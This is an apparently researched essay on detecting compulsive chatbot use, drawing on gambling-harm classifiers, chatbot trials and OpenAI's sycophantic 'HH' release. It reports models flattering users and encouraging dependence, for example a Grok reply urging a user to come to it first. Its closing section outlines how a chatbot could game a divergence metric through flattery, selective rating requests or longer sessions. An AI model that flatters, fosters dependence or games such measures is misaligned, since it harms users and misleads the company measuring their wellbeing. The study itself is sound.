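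*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports from interviews with employees that users preferred the answers of one candidate version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH did best of the candidates on both measures, so an analyst looking for divergence between them would have found none.

HH was also extremely flattering and prolonged conversations too much. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tested it in what OpenAI calls a vibe check and thought it felt off. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April because the numbers were good, then began withdrawing it three days later after users complained that it praised absurd ideas. The company later called the release "the wrong call".

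The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, a few people who talked to the model noticed something that both measures had missed.

Part of the reason may be that OpenAI had added one of the measures, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to the signals used in training. HH was therefore partly trained to earn good ratings, which made high ratings poor evidence that it was good for people. Any company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings makes divergence harder to detect, because the training also keeps the ratings up.

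The episode shows that returns and ratings can rise together for a product that its own maker soon judged harmful. It doesn't show that HH made anyone compulsive. HH was ChatGPT's default model for only a few days, and the published results are averages, so some testers may have returned more while enjoying it less.

Two experiments make it unlikely that this was a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering chatbot's answers 9 percent higher than a less flattering one's and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering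 one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

Both experiments measured what people said or chose on the day, so they can't show whether the enjoyment lasts. If the enjoyment wears off while the visits continue, the divergence might appear months later, after much of the harm has been done.

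### What gambling companies can detect

The best-tested detectors of compulsive use come from online gambling. Several European countries require gambling companies to identify customers at risk, and every bet, deposit and withdrawal leaves a record. A review called *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* found 31 academic studies of such detectors and 11 commercial systems.

Most of them are classifiers, programs that learn from data on customers whose status is known and then score new customers. Ghaharian and colleagues describe 65 types of information that researchers have given these classifiers, in five groups: betting, payments, when and how often the person plays, use of tools such as spending limits, and personal details such as age.

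Researchers usually identify problem gamblers by asking customers to complete the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It has nine questions, four about gambling behaviour and five about its harmful consequences (Auer and Griffiths, 2022, *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*). Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling.

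Even this well-established questionnaire gives messy results on a gambling website. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, started with 6,352 casino customers in Britain, Canada and Spain. A suspicious number got the maximum score of 27, mostly by clicking the same answer nine times. The researchers dropped everyone who had finished in under a minute, which left 1,743.

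Other studies use self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the company to block their account for a time. Self-exclusion is easy to record but a poor substitute for a questionnaire. Hopfgartner and colleagues cite a study of 7,732 people who had excluded themselves, half of whom had gambled for less than a week beforehand. Many people with serious problems never exclude themselves.

Researchers often report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen problem gambler gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen customer without a problem, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

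Some of the best results come from Quebec, where Murch and Kairouz (2023), in *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System*, report that a system using a year of account records correctly identified 82 percent of high-risk customers and 72 percent of the rest. Thirty months later, on a new sample from the same website, the figures were 82 and 74 percent. Hopfgartner and colleagues suspect that an earlier analysis of the Quebec customers looked better than it should have, because anyone who had placed a single bet in the past year could take part. People who bet only once are fairly easy to tell from active gamblers.

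A system with 82 percent sensitivity and 72 percent specificity would be much less useful in a chatbot. If 2 percent of users were compulsive, about 6 percent of the people it flagged would be true cases.

Classifiers usually perform worse on customers unlike those in their training data. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* describes a test with 25,720 customers of three companies in six countries. The researchers trained classifiers on five countries at a time and tested them on the sixth. One company operated in four of the countries, so the training data always included some of its customers, but the other two companies' customers were tested with no one from the same company in the training data. The table shows the best result for each country, alongside Hopfgartner and colleagues' results.

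| What the classifier predicted | Customers in the test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exclusion next month | A new country, familiar company | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Self-exclusion next month | A new country and a new company | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| A questionnaire score of 8 or more | A new country | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| A questionnaire score of 8 or more | A country included in the training data | 0.65 to 0.72 |

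These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers tried five kinds of classifier and the table shows only the best result. Even so, a company that bought a detector trained on another company's customers should expect it to work noticeably less well. A chatbot company would have the same problem after a large update, when its own users start behaving differently.

The self-exclusion data also illustrate the base-rate problem. People who had excluded themselves in the previous 30 days were about eight times as likely as others to do so the following month. That is a strong sign, yet only 26 of the 204 people who showed it excluded themselves again, and they were a small share of the 414 people who excluded themselves that month.

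Frequency and spending were poor signs of problem gambling. In Hopfgartner and colleagues' study, the total someone had deposited in the past month identified problem gamblers about as well as guessing. Problem gamblers had been active on 7 days on average, and others on 8. In Auer and Griffiths' earlier sample, problem gamblers had also bet on fewer days than others, possibly because more of them had temporarily blocked themselves from gambling. A rule that flagged only people who returned more often would have missed those who were trying to stop. Repeated deposits within one session and sessions that ended with the account nearly empty were better signs, and they suggest that someone is chasing their losses.

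A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of an empty account. Repeating a question after a complete answer, or returning minutes after saying goodbye, might come closest, but researchers would have to test whether these behaviours indicate compulsion.

### Adding a satisfaction question

Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, matched the accounts of 1,470 Australian customers to survey responses. The survey included the problem gambling questionnaire and a question about satisfaction with gambling, which is something like a liking rating. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.752 from a month of account data alone. Adding satisfaction raised it to 0.837, and also adding the number of gambling accounts the person held raised it to 0.850.

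The large gain from this single question about satisfaction is the best available evidence that a company should measure enjoyment as well as use. *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, the University of Sydney's summary of the study, reports that satisfaction predicted who was at high risk better than any other survey answer.

Still, it is not a test of divergence, because people rated their satisfaction only once and the classifier had no data on whether it had changed. They also gave that rating in the same survey as the questions about harm, and someone who has just admitted to money troubles may feel less satisfied with gambling. The ratings could also partly reflect whether people had been losing. A better test would measure satisfaction every month to find out whether a fall predicted problems that hadn't yet appeared.

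Classifiers given six months of account data did no better than those given one month. This is weak evidence that longer histories add little, although the classifiers used totals and averages for each period and not the trend within it.

Many flags were wrong even in this group, where problem gambling was far more common than compulsive chatbot use is likely to be. Depending on the version tested, 33 to 50 percent of flagged customers were at high risk. The university's summary recommends using the results to offer proportionate support, not to label anyone a problem gambler.

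Companies' own claims are harder to judge. Ghaharian and colleagues list advertised accuracies of 80, 87 and over 90 percent, and note that if 10 percent of customers have a problem, a system that flags nobody is 90 percent accurate. If 2 percent of a chatbot's users had a problem, flagging nobody would be 98 percent accurate.

Gamblers seem willing to accept many mistakes from a tool that detects problem gambling. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, asked Canadian online gamblers how accurate a detector should be before a company uses it. Their answers implied a minimum sensitivity of about 74 percent and a specificity of about 69 percent. Chatbot users might be less tolerant, since if 2 percent of them used the chatbot compulsively, fewer than one in 20 of the people such a detector flagged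 would be compulsive users.

Outsiders can at least examine some gambling detectors. AlphaGalileo's *Open source model provides new insight into risky gambling behaviour* reports that University of Amsterdam researchers published one in August 2026, after training it on every bet at 13 Dutch online casinos over two years. They had access to the bets because Dutch law requires casinos to share their data with independent researchers. A regulator can now compare a casino's own risk scores with those from the public model.

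### Questionnaires and offers of limits

To find out whether divergence indicates compulsion, researchers need to compare it with a measure other than visits and ratings. A questionnaire is the cheapest option, but chatbot researchers have none as well established as the gambling index. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that these researchers use scales they wrote, scales borrowed from research on phones or social media, and a few designed and validated for AI.

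These scales don't all measure the same thing. One has a section on "functional dependence", meaning trust in what a language model produces, so a user could score highly on it simply because the chatbot is usually right. Suh and colleagues used nine of the 11 questions from an existing ChatGPT scale and added one of their own. They left out the question about trying and failing to cut down, probably the most important one for a study of compulsion, because another part of their survey covered it. There is also no official diagnosis, so there is no agreed clinical standard to check the scales against.

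A high divergence score would be only a first step in identifying compulsion. Researchers who don't know the scores could interview a sample of high and low scorers about failed attempts to stop and about harm to their work, sleep or relationships. If divergence is a reliable sign of compulsion, the high scorers should report much more of both.

Offering people a limit on their use avoids some weaknesses of questionnaires because it relies on what they are willing to give up. In *Digital Addiction*, people gave up an average of $4.20 to keep limits on their phone apps for three weeks. A chatbot company could make the same offer to users whose visits rose while their ratings fell, and to similar users who didn't show this pattern. People who keep breaking their own resolutions to cut back have a reason to pay for a limit, unlike people who visit often because of a deadline. The test would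 miss people who don't think they have a problem, and it would work badly for people who need the chatbot for their job.

No study seems to have made this offer to chatbot users. The nearest figure comes from a trial that required participants to accept $40 a week to stop using AI. That figure measures something different, because people want to be paid for giving up a useful tool whether or not they have trouble controlling their use of it.

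### Two weeks without AI

That trial is the largest test so far of what happens when people stop using AI assistants. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

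People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again. They also saw more people in person. Neither mood nor general wellbeing changed significantly, and people spent about as much time working as before.

These effects are small. People also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

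Because the trial assigned participants at random, it is good evidence that everyday AI use makes some people a little lonelier. The likely explanation is that a convenient tool can replace some contact with other people, even for someone who could easily stop using it, which has little to do with compulsion. More than 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues.

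The trial can't directly show whether divergence is a sign of compulsion, because Zhao and colleagues didn't record how much people enjoyed each visit. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts but no larger for people who spent more time with AI each day, which is another reason not to treat heavy use as a sign of harm. Compulsive users were also less likely to be in the trial, since anyone who couldn't face two weeks without AI for $80 was unlikely to sign up.

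The follow-up shows why such a trial needs logs as well as surveys. Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it much less than the others did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' recorded use didn't differ significantly. This subset may have been too small to reveal a real difference, but people may also have overestimated how much they had changed.

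People who fail to abstain may be the most useful for studying compulsion. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the trial, 49 used an AI assistant despite agreeing not to, although it could cost them the $80 bonus. Some presumably did so because they had an urgent task. If researchers had also collected ratings beforehand, they could have checked whether people who had been returning more often but giving lower ratings were more likely to break their promise.

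A trial could test whether divergence indicates compulsion by recruiting people whose use and enjoyment had diverged, along with equally frequent users whose hadn't, and randomly assigning some of each group to stop. If divergence does indicate compulsion, the people with it should find it harder to stop and benefit more from stopping. Researchers would need many participants to detect the benefit, though. If only 14 percent of the people with divergence were compulsive, as in the invented example, and stopping improved those people's wellbeing by half a standard deviation but did nothing for the rest, the average improvement among people with divergence would be only 0.07 standard deviations.

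## What a chatbot could detect about its own users

Even a company with complete records would find it hard to tell compulsive use from a busy month. A chatbot working alone would find it harder, because it usually has only the current conversation and perhaps some notes from earlier ones. A model-side detector is one the chatbot runs itself, using the information it has about the user. The company can run a different kind on its servers, where it keeps session times and ratings, and outsiders can look for trends in public posts.

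### What each party can see

Suppose Dana opens a new chat on each of her 18 visits in week eight. Without memory, the model starts each chat with no record of the earlier ones. Many chatbots can now save notes between conversations, but a note that she is learning Spanish doesn't show how often she visits. If she presses thumbs-down, the rating normally goes to the company, not to the model she is talking to.

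The chatbot can read what a user writes. If she says she had promised herself not to open the app tonight, that is better evidence of compulsion than any count of her visits.

The company has the time of every visit a user makes, any ratings she gives, and usually the text of her conversations. It can also run experiments, such as giving some users a different version of the chatbot. But it doesn't know how much she enjoyed the visits she didn't rate, or how often she uses a rival chatbot. If she switches from a rival, her visits will rise even if her total use of chatbots stays the same.

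Researchers outside a chatbot company usually have only public posts, but some ask people to donate their data. For example, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) links survey answers about depression to people's ChatGPT histories over time. Donated histories can show how often people return, but researchers would still have to ask how much they enjoyed each visit.

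| | The model | The company | Readers of public posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often someone returns | Missing, unless the company supplies it | Recorded, except for rival services | Missing, apart from what people report |
| How much they enjoy it | Hints in what they write | Known only for rated visits | Missing for almost every visit |
| Both trends for one person | Missing | Available if the company keeps asking | Missing |
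| Why they came | Often clear from the request | Often clear, if it analyses the text | Known only if they explain |
| Failed attempts to stop | Known only if they mention them | Partly visible, for example in broken limits | Known only if they post about them |

Only the company can measure divergence, and even it has to collect ratings more regularly than most companies do.

### Recognizing dependence in a conversation

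A model can recognize many signs of dependence in text, but not yet compulsive return. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories that adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. They defined 14 behaviours that can accompany unhealthy reliance, such as letting the AI settle an emotional question or treating it as the only one who can meet the user's needs. Three to five people coded each of 114 conversations. At least one behaviour appeared in 63 percent of the conversations, but only about 10 percent of users' messages. Harm linked to the relationship with the AI, such as distress or loss of autonomy, appeared in 10.5 percent of the conversations.

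The researchers then tested whether three openly available language models could find the same behaviours. For 12 of the 14, at least one setup met their standard, but none did for compulsive return. The human coders had found it only once, and they agreed about it less than about any other behaviour for which the researchers could calculate agreement.

People may return compulsively without writing about it. A detector that analyzes only text would miss someone who opens an app twenty times a day to chat about football. The histories were also mostly too short to show a habit. Among the 63 people with usable timestamps, the median history covered about two and a half hours and contained two sessions.

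The detectors would also raise more false alarms in practice than their scores suggest. Nguyen and colleagues tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour, and they warn against reading the scores as real-world precision. The best detector for emotional dependence on the AI scored 0.78 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but this behaviour appeared in only about 1.4 percent of users' messages. If the two kinds of error were equally common in the test, only about one in six of the messages it flagged in the full collection would be correct. The real figure could be higher, because the researchers made half of the negative examples difficult to classify.

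Recognizing dependence is useful only if the model then responds well. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely available models in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. Another language model played four invented users, who started with ordinary requests and grew steadily more attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. One Grok model told a user to come to it first because it was always available. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher scores mean more encouragement of attachment and dependence, the models' averages ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok.

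Two AI judges scored every reply. One was itself a Claude model, but the other, from OpenAI, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order. The judges agreed much less about whether a given kind of pressure had changed a model's behaviour, and reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons. A company that used an AI judge to decide whether its chatbot was encouraging dependence could therefore get a different answer from a different judge.

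In the 810 simulated conversations behind *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots behaved in more concerning ways as a conversation went on. This behavior increased earlier and more steeply when the simulated user sought dependence. Chatbots may therefore be least reliable with users who seek dependence, the group that is most important to detect.

Each of these tests covered only single conversations, but compulsive use develops over many. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole histories of conversations while varying the pauses between sessions, the order in which people disclose things and the memory settings. It also warns that simulated dependence is not evidence that real people become dependent. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for compulsive use.

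A chatbot with memory may not use it to protect users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations from four countries in the Global South. In the high-risk cases, people had usually told ChatGPT about the relevant danger, such as an ulcer or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT used this information to adjust its tone and content but didn't add warnings or refer people to a doctor.

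OpenAI has had more success with a purpose-built system, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. In tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

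Safety summaries don't cover compulsive use, but a company could adapt the method. If Dana wrote on Monday that she wanted to stop using the chatbot at night, a model that had a short note of this and the current time could bring it up when she came back at 2 a.m. on Wednesday.

### What OpenAI has measured

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which analyzed more than 3 million conversations, is the largest published attempt to combine chatbot records with users' opinions. OpenAI's researchers built 25 classifiers, each using a language model to answer one question about a conversation. Five covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. If one of these was positive, the system ran related classifiers from the other 20, which covered narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet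 name. The system made about 36 million classifications in total.

The analysis focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of them with heavy users, meaning anyone who was among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Most heavy users rarely or never triggered a given classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

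For each heavy user who was active on at least 14 days, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered a classifier. The slopes for Dana's visits and ratings were calculated the same way. Most of the lines were flat or falling, but a few people's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the rise.

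OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a survey. One question asked whether people considered ChatGPT a friend, and those who agreed had more emotional conversations. But only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English to be included in this comparison. Each person's answers also came from a single survey that did not track their enjoyment. OpenAI therefore had trends in what people talked about, but could not show whether people were using ChatGPT more while enjoying it less.

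In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The Decoder calculated that 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

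These criteria reflect harm more directly than a count of visits. But OpenAI gave no error rate for the estimate, and warned that finding such rare cases means accepting some false positives. It reported that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, but on ratings of the chatbot's replies, not on whether users were dependent. The measure would also probably miss people who compulsively ask factual questions, because they may show no attachment to the chatbot.

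OpenAI's more recent work has focused on testing replies before a model's release. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes taking real conversations with an earlier model, replacing the final reply with one from the new model, and using automatic labels to count unsafe replies. The company forecast that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. This method can find bad replies before anyone receives them, but because no user reads the new replies, it can't show whether they would have brought users back the next day.

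### What outsiders can learn from Reddit

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, tested how much outsiders could have learned from 137,154 posts on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Their monitor, PuLSE, automatically groups posts into themes, and the researchers choose which themes to follow. For each one, it tests the hypothesis that

average level in new posts ≤ 1.05 × average level in past posts

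and raises an alert when the evidence against the hypothesis is strong enough. An ordinary test would produce more and more false alarms if someone ran it every day. PuLSE uses a kind that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, here 10 percent, however often the researchers check.

When Dai and colleagues ran PuLSE on past data, it raised an alert about people using ChatGPT for therapy as early as 29 October 2024, six months before OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update. The result depended on good themes, since themes learned from the forum's first 16 weeks never produced an alert. The researchers also already knew which theme had turned out to matter, which made the task easier than it would have been in 2024.

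PuLSE can't show whether an individual is using a chatbot more but enjoying it less, because the median person in the data posted only once, and only 32 of the 89,346 people posted more than 50 times. A theme can also become more common in posts because people are more willing to discuss something they were already doing. PuLSE is more useful as an independent check on a company. If a company reported no change in compulsive use while posts about being unable to stop kept rising, a regulator would have a reason to ask for its data.

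### How a detector could work

The company would first need a baseline for each person. It could skip their first month, when novelty affects ratings most, and then count their visits each week. After a few randomly chosen visits, it would ask how much they had enjoyed that visit. It should also track different kinds of visit separately, such as Dana's work questions and her evening conversations.

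The next step is to estimate both trends along with their uncertainty. The company could flag someone only if

lower limit of the return trend > 0

upper limit of the rating trend < δ

where the limits are the ends of 95 percent intervals, and δ (delta) is the smallest rise in enjoyment that the company would count as a real improvement. The second condition covers both flat and falling ratings, but it requires evidence that they aren't rising.

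Suppose δ is half a point a week. Over eight weeks, Dana's sessions rose by 1.7 a week (interval 1.1 to 2.3) and her ratings fell by 2.7 points a week (interval 1.8 to 3.6), so she meets both conditions. Someone with only a few scattered ratings would have a much wider interval and usually wouldn't be flagged.

The company would check these trends repeatedly, so it should use a test like PuLSE's. If it limited each person's chance of ever getting a false alarm to 0.1 percent, however often it checked, it would expect at most 1,000 false alarms among a million users whose trends met neither condition. It would take longer to detect a real change, but that may be acceptable, since waiting a few months would also rule out many trends caused by deadlines or passing enthusiasms.

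The company should follow a flag with a question, because the trends don't show why someone's use changed. Separating Dana's work questions from her evening conversations might show that the evening conversations hadn't changed, but the work questions could still meet both conditions, with more visits and flat ratings. The company could ask, "Do you use this less than you'd like, about as much as you'd like, or more than you'd like?" and ask those who answer "more" whether they have tried to cut down. Asking about reliance makes sense because in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, reliance was the most prominent theme among the survey items that best matched young adults' own sense of being dependent.

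The company should also ask some users it hasn't flagged the same question. Suppose 30 percent of flagged users and 10 percent of the others say they use the chatbot more than they'd like. Flagged users would then be three times as likely to say so. If the figures were 12 and 10 percent, the detector would be barely better than choosing people at random, and the company should probably abandon it. Surveying unflagged users would also include frequent users who have stopped rating their visits and so have no rating trend to test.

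Finally, the company would offer a response and test whether it worked. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) recommends micro-randomized tests for emotional chatbots, in which a random draw determines whether to intervene each time an occasion arises. It also recommends recording periods when people don't use the chatbot. A good measure of success would be whether people later say they use the chatbot about as much as they want to, rather than whether they visit less, since not everyone wants to cut down.

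Most of this work would happen on the company's servers. The chatbot could ask the question at a natural pause in the conversation and discuss the answer without receiving the person's full visit history.

### Which responses might help

Asking people about their use is easy and does little harm if the company flagged them by mistake. The question alone may be enough to help someone who hadn't noticed how much they were using the chatbot. No published trial seems to have tested this with chatbot users. The company could test it by asking a random half of the people it flags and comparing their later use and satisfaction with those of the other half.

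Many people would learn something from seeing their own usage data, since people badly misjudge how often they pick up their phones. A chart could show Dana that she went from 5 sessions a week to 18. But information alone may not change much. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, reminders of recent use didn't stop people from underestimating their future use, while optional limits reduced their phone use. A chart would probably work better with an optional limit.

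OpenAI began showing break reminders during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, but it published no trial results with the announcement. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT asked whether it was a good time for a break and offered two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button suited someone who wanted to leave because the conversation had been useless. A reminder based on session length would also miss people who make many short visits, including Dana if her extra sessions are quick questions.

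A trial of break prompts should count visits over the following weeks as well as how many people leave right after a prompt, because breaks increased long-term use in Saig and Rosenfeld's simulations.

The evidence for a less warm style is better. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, rising wanting combined with falling liking was slightly less common among people who had a distant chatbot. But each person had the same version throughout, so the trial didn't test what happens when a chatbot that someone already likes becomes colder.

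Making a chatbot colder can hurt people. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion over more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the person felt rejected, grieved for it and stopped using it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the colder GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30 percent of the complaints that Dai and colleagues found in the first week involved emotional engagement. The users a company had flagged would be the most likely to suffer if it suddenly made its chatbot colder for them.

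OpenAI has tried a gentler version, training ChatGPT to stay friendly while encouraging people to spend time with others. In one of its examples, a user says they prefer talking to AI, and the chatbot thanks them but says it should add to the good things people give them, not replace them. OpenAI estimates that this update cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 percent. That estimate covers only the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI didn't report whether users became less dependent.

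The company could also leave flagged sessions out of the data it uses to train the chatbot. This wouldn't directly help the people in those sessions, but it would keep their visits and thumbs-up ratings from training the next model to behave the same way. No one seems to have tested this with a chatbot. The closest evidence is Zou and colleagues' trial on a video platform, which suggests that a company can ignore misleading signs of interest without losing users.

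Removing these sessions completely would give the model less practice with people who are struggling. It would be better not to use the ratings and return counts as rewards, but to keep some of the conversations, with the users' permission, as examples for which experts could write better replies.

### Privacy and consent

Even a detector that used only visit times and ratings would create a sensitive new record, perhaps a label such as "possible compulsive use" on someone's account. A hacker could steal that label, a court could demand it, or a partner who shares the account could see a message about it.

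The company can reduce these risks and keep the detector. It can calculate the trends without reading conversations and delete the result after a few weeks. If it needs to know why people came, it can use an automatic system that returns only classifications and keeps none of the conversation text, as OpenAI reports doing in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, written with MIT Media Lab. Nguyen and colleagues ran their models on their own machines to avoid sending donated conversations to an outside company.

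Employees have little reason to read conversations for signs of compulsive use, which is much less urgent than self-harm or a threat to someone else. OpenAI sends chats to human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to harm someone else, but it has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

Consent is a harder issue. Requiring people to sign up would miss anyone who doesn't think they have a problem, but including everyone would mean monitoring people's self-control without asking them. Requiring sign-up seems better while the error rate is unknown, and those who sign up are probably the most willing to act on a warning. It also fits the view of OpenAI's researchers, who wrote that users should be informed about experiments on emotional wellbeing and choose whether to take part.

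### Paternalism

Adults are entitled to spend their evenings talking to a chatbot, and a company may be wrong about what is good for them. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' data told her AI companion that it had helped keep her alive and that she felt guilty for not making more time for it. A detector might reasonably flag her, but taking the companion away could be dangerous.

The company can avoid most of this objection by asking the user a question and accepting the answer. If Dana says she is happy with her use, the company can leave her alone for six months. The question would be no more intrusive than a bank asking whether a customer wants an alert when they overspend.

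The weakness of this approach is that some people don't see the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who had acted on false beliefs expressed no regret. But a divergence between use and enjoyment is far too uncertain a sign to justify overruling someone about their own life. Any case for stepping in against a person's wishes has to rest on more direct evidence, such as a conversation that reveals immediate danger.

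### The company's interest in keeping users

A chatbot company usually earns more if people keep their subscriptions, so it has a reason to set the threshold for flagging users very high. Its product may also encourage the compulsion it is trying to detect. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes people whose AI companions often expressed needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for looking after them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him.

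Some companies say they don't want this kind of engagement. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic writes that products optimized for engagement or attention can fail to serve people's long-term interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

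This standard fits the distinction between wanting and liking, and whether people would endorse their reliance is a stricter test than whether they enjoyed a reply. But it is hard for Claude to apply alone. It can notice that someone has mentioned trying to stop, but it normally can't count their visits or ask a month later whether they regret them. Anthropic would have to measure those things to find out whether people return to Claude as they would to a good friend.

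A company's assurances would be more credible if outsiders could check them. The company could publish how many people it flagged, how many of them said they used the chatbot more than they wanted to, and how many still said so three months later. It could also let independent researchers test the detector on its records, as Dutch casinos must do with their betting data.

### Closing the gap with flattery

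The most serious objection is that a system rewarded for reducing divergence could succeed without reducing compulsion. Suppose a company scores each version of its chatbot by the average of

gap = return trend − rating trend

among its users, and prefers versions with a smaller gap. Dana's gap is 1.7 − (−2.7) = 4.4. A more flattering version might make her sessions rise by 3 a week and her ratings by 3 points. Her gap would then be zero, although her visits were growing faster than before.

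This is plausible, because people already rate flattering replies highly and say they are more likely to return for them. The chatbot could also cheat by requesting ratings only after pleasant conversations, stretching out each visit so that people start fewer sessions, or discouraging the dull but useful questions that lower the average rating.

Keeping the detector's results out of the training rewards is the obvious precaution, but it wouldn't be enough if managers still chose between finished versions by comparing their gaps. OpenAI's overly agreeable update reached the public partly because it had done well in this kind of comparison.

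A company could judge each version of its chatbot on measures that flattery is less likely to improve. It could test for flattery directly, check whether people keep to limits they set for themselves, and ask them months later whether they are glad they spent the time. Each of these measures is still open to manipulation, since a persuasive chatbot could convince a user that she doesn't need a limit. So the follow-up questions should come from outside the chat, preferably from someone whose pay doesn't depend on users coming back.
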